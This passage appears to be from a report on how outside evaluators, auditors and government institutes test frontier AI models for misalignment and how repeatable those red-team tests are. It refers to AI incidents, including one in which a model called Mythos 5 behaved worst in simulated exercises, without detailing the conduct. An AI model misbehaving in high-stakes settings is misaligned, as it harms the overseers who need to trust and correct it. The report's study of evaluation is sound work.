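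Anthropic had even more control over a review of its August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the report itself, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, readers have no way of knowing whether a company has vetoed other reviews.

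Outside evaluators got better terms in autumn 2026. METR's investigation of Anthropic's four incidents runs for an initial eight weeks. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

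Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start before the standards are set. An audit of controls also differs from a red-team test, because an auditor could confirm that a company ran its tests and followed up the findings without attacking the model.

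Official guidance remains general. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, but this duty does not settle which attacker, budget or judge to use. The UK government describes AISI's work as continuous evaluation, in which AISI runs tests before and after release and shares the findings with developers. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes to work with companies on practices that could later inform formal standards, and states that AISI is not seeking to impose requirements.

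These arrangements differ in who could repeat a test:

| Arrangement | What the outsiders can use | Who could repeat the test |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tests before release | An early version of the model, for a short time | Only someone to whom Anthropic gives the same version |
| Evaluators embedded at Anthropic | Internal records, staff and models | The evaluators, while their access lasts |
| Assessors embedded at OpenAI | Whatever the agreed scope covers | The assessors, within that scope |
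| Published transcript and testing tool | The Mythos 5 transcript and Petri, a public version of Anthropic's testing program | Anyone, on models they can use |

Embedded evaluators can best check a developer's claims because they can see failed tests, server errors and results that the company left out. They could also measure a test's repeatability by rerunning it on the same version of the model. But readers outside the company have to trust the evaluators, much as they previously had to trust the company. A second team could check the result only if the developer preserved that version and gave the team access to it.

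Petri and the published transcript let many more people take part. A university group could replay the Mythos 5 incident on another model, or show that Anthropic had judged the incident too harshly or too leniently. The group could not reproduce Anthropic's figures exactly, because the internal version of Petri has more complex features than the first public release.

The work on AISI's incident comes closest to an independent replication. AISI and Anthropic each built simulations of the exercise and found that Mythos 5 behaved worst. They did not follow a common written protocol, so differences between their rates would be hard to interpret, but their agreement on the worst model is more convincing than either result alone.

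Keeping tests secret makes them harder to repeat, since outsiders can't rerun attacks they aren't allowed to see. An embedded evaluator or a government institute could hold the attacks, run them on each new version and publish the counts. A second institute with the same attacks could then check those results. To keep the attacks secret from the developers, both would have to run the tests somewhere the developers could not record the prompts.
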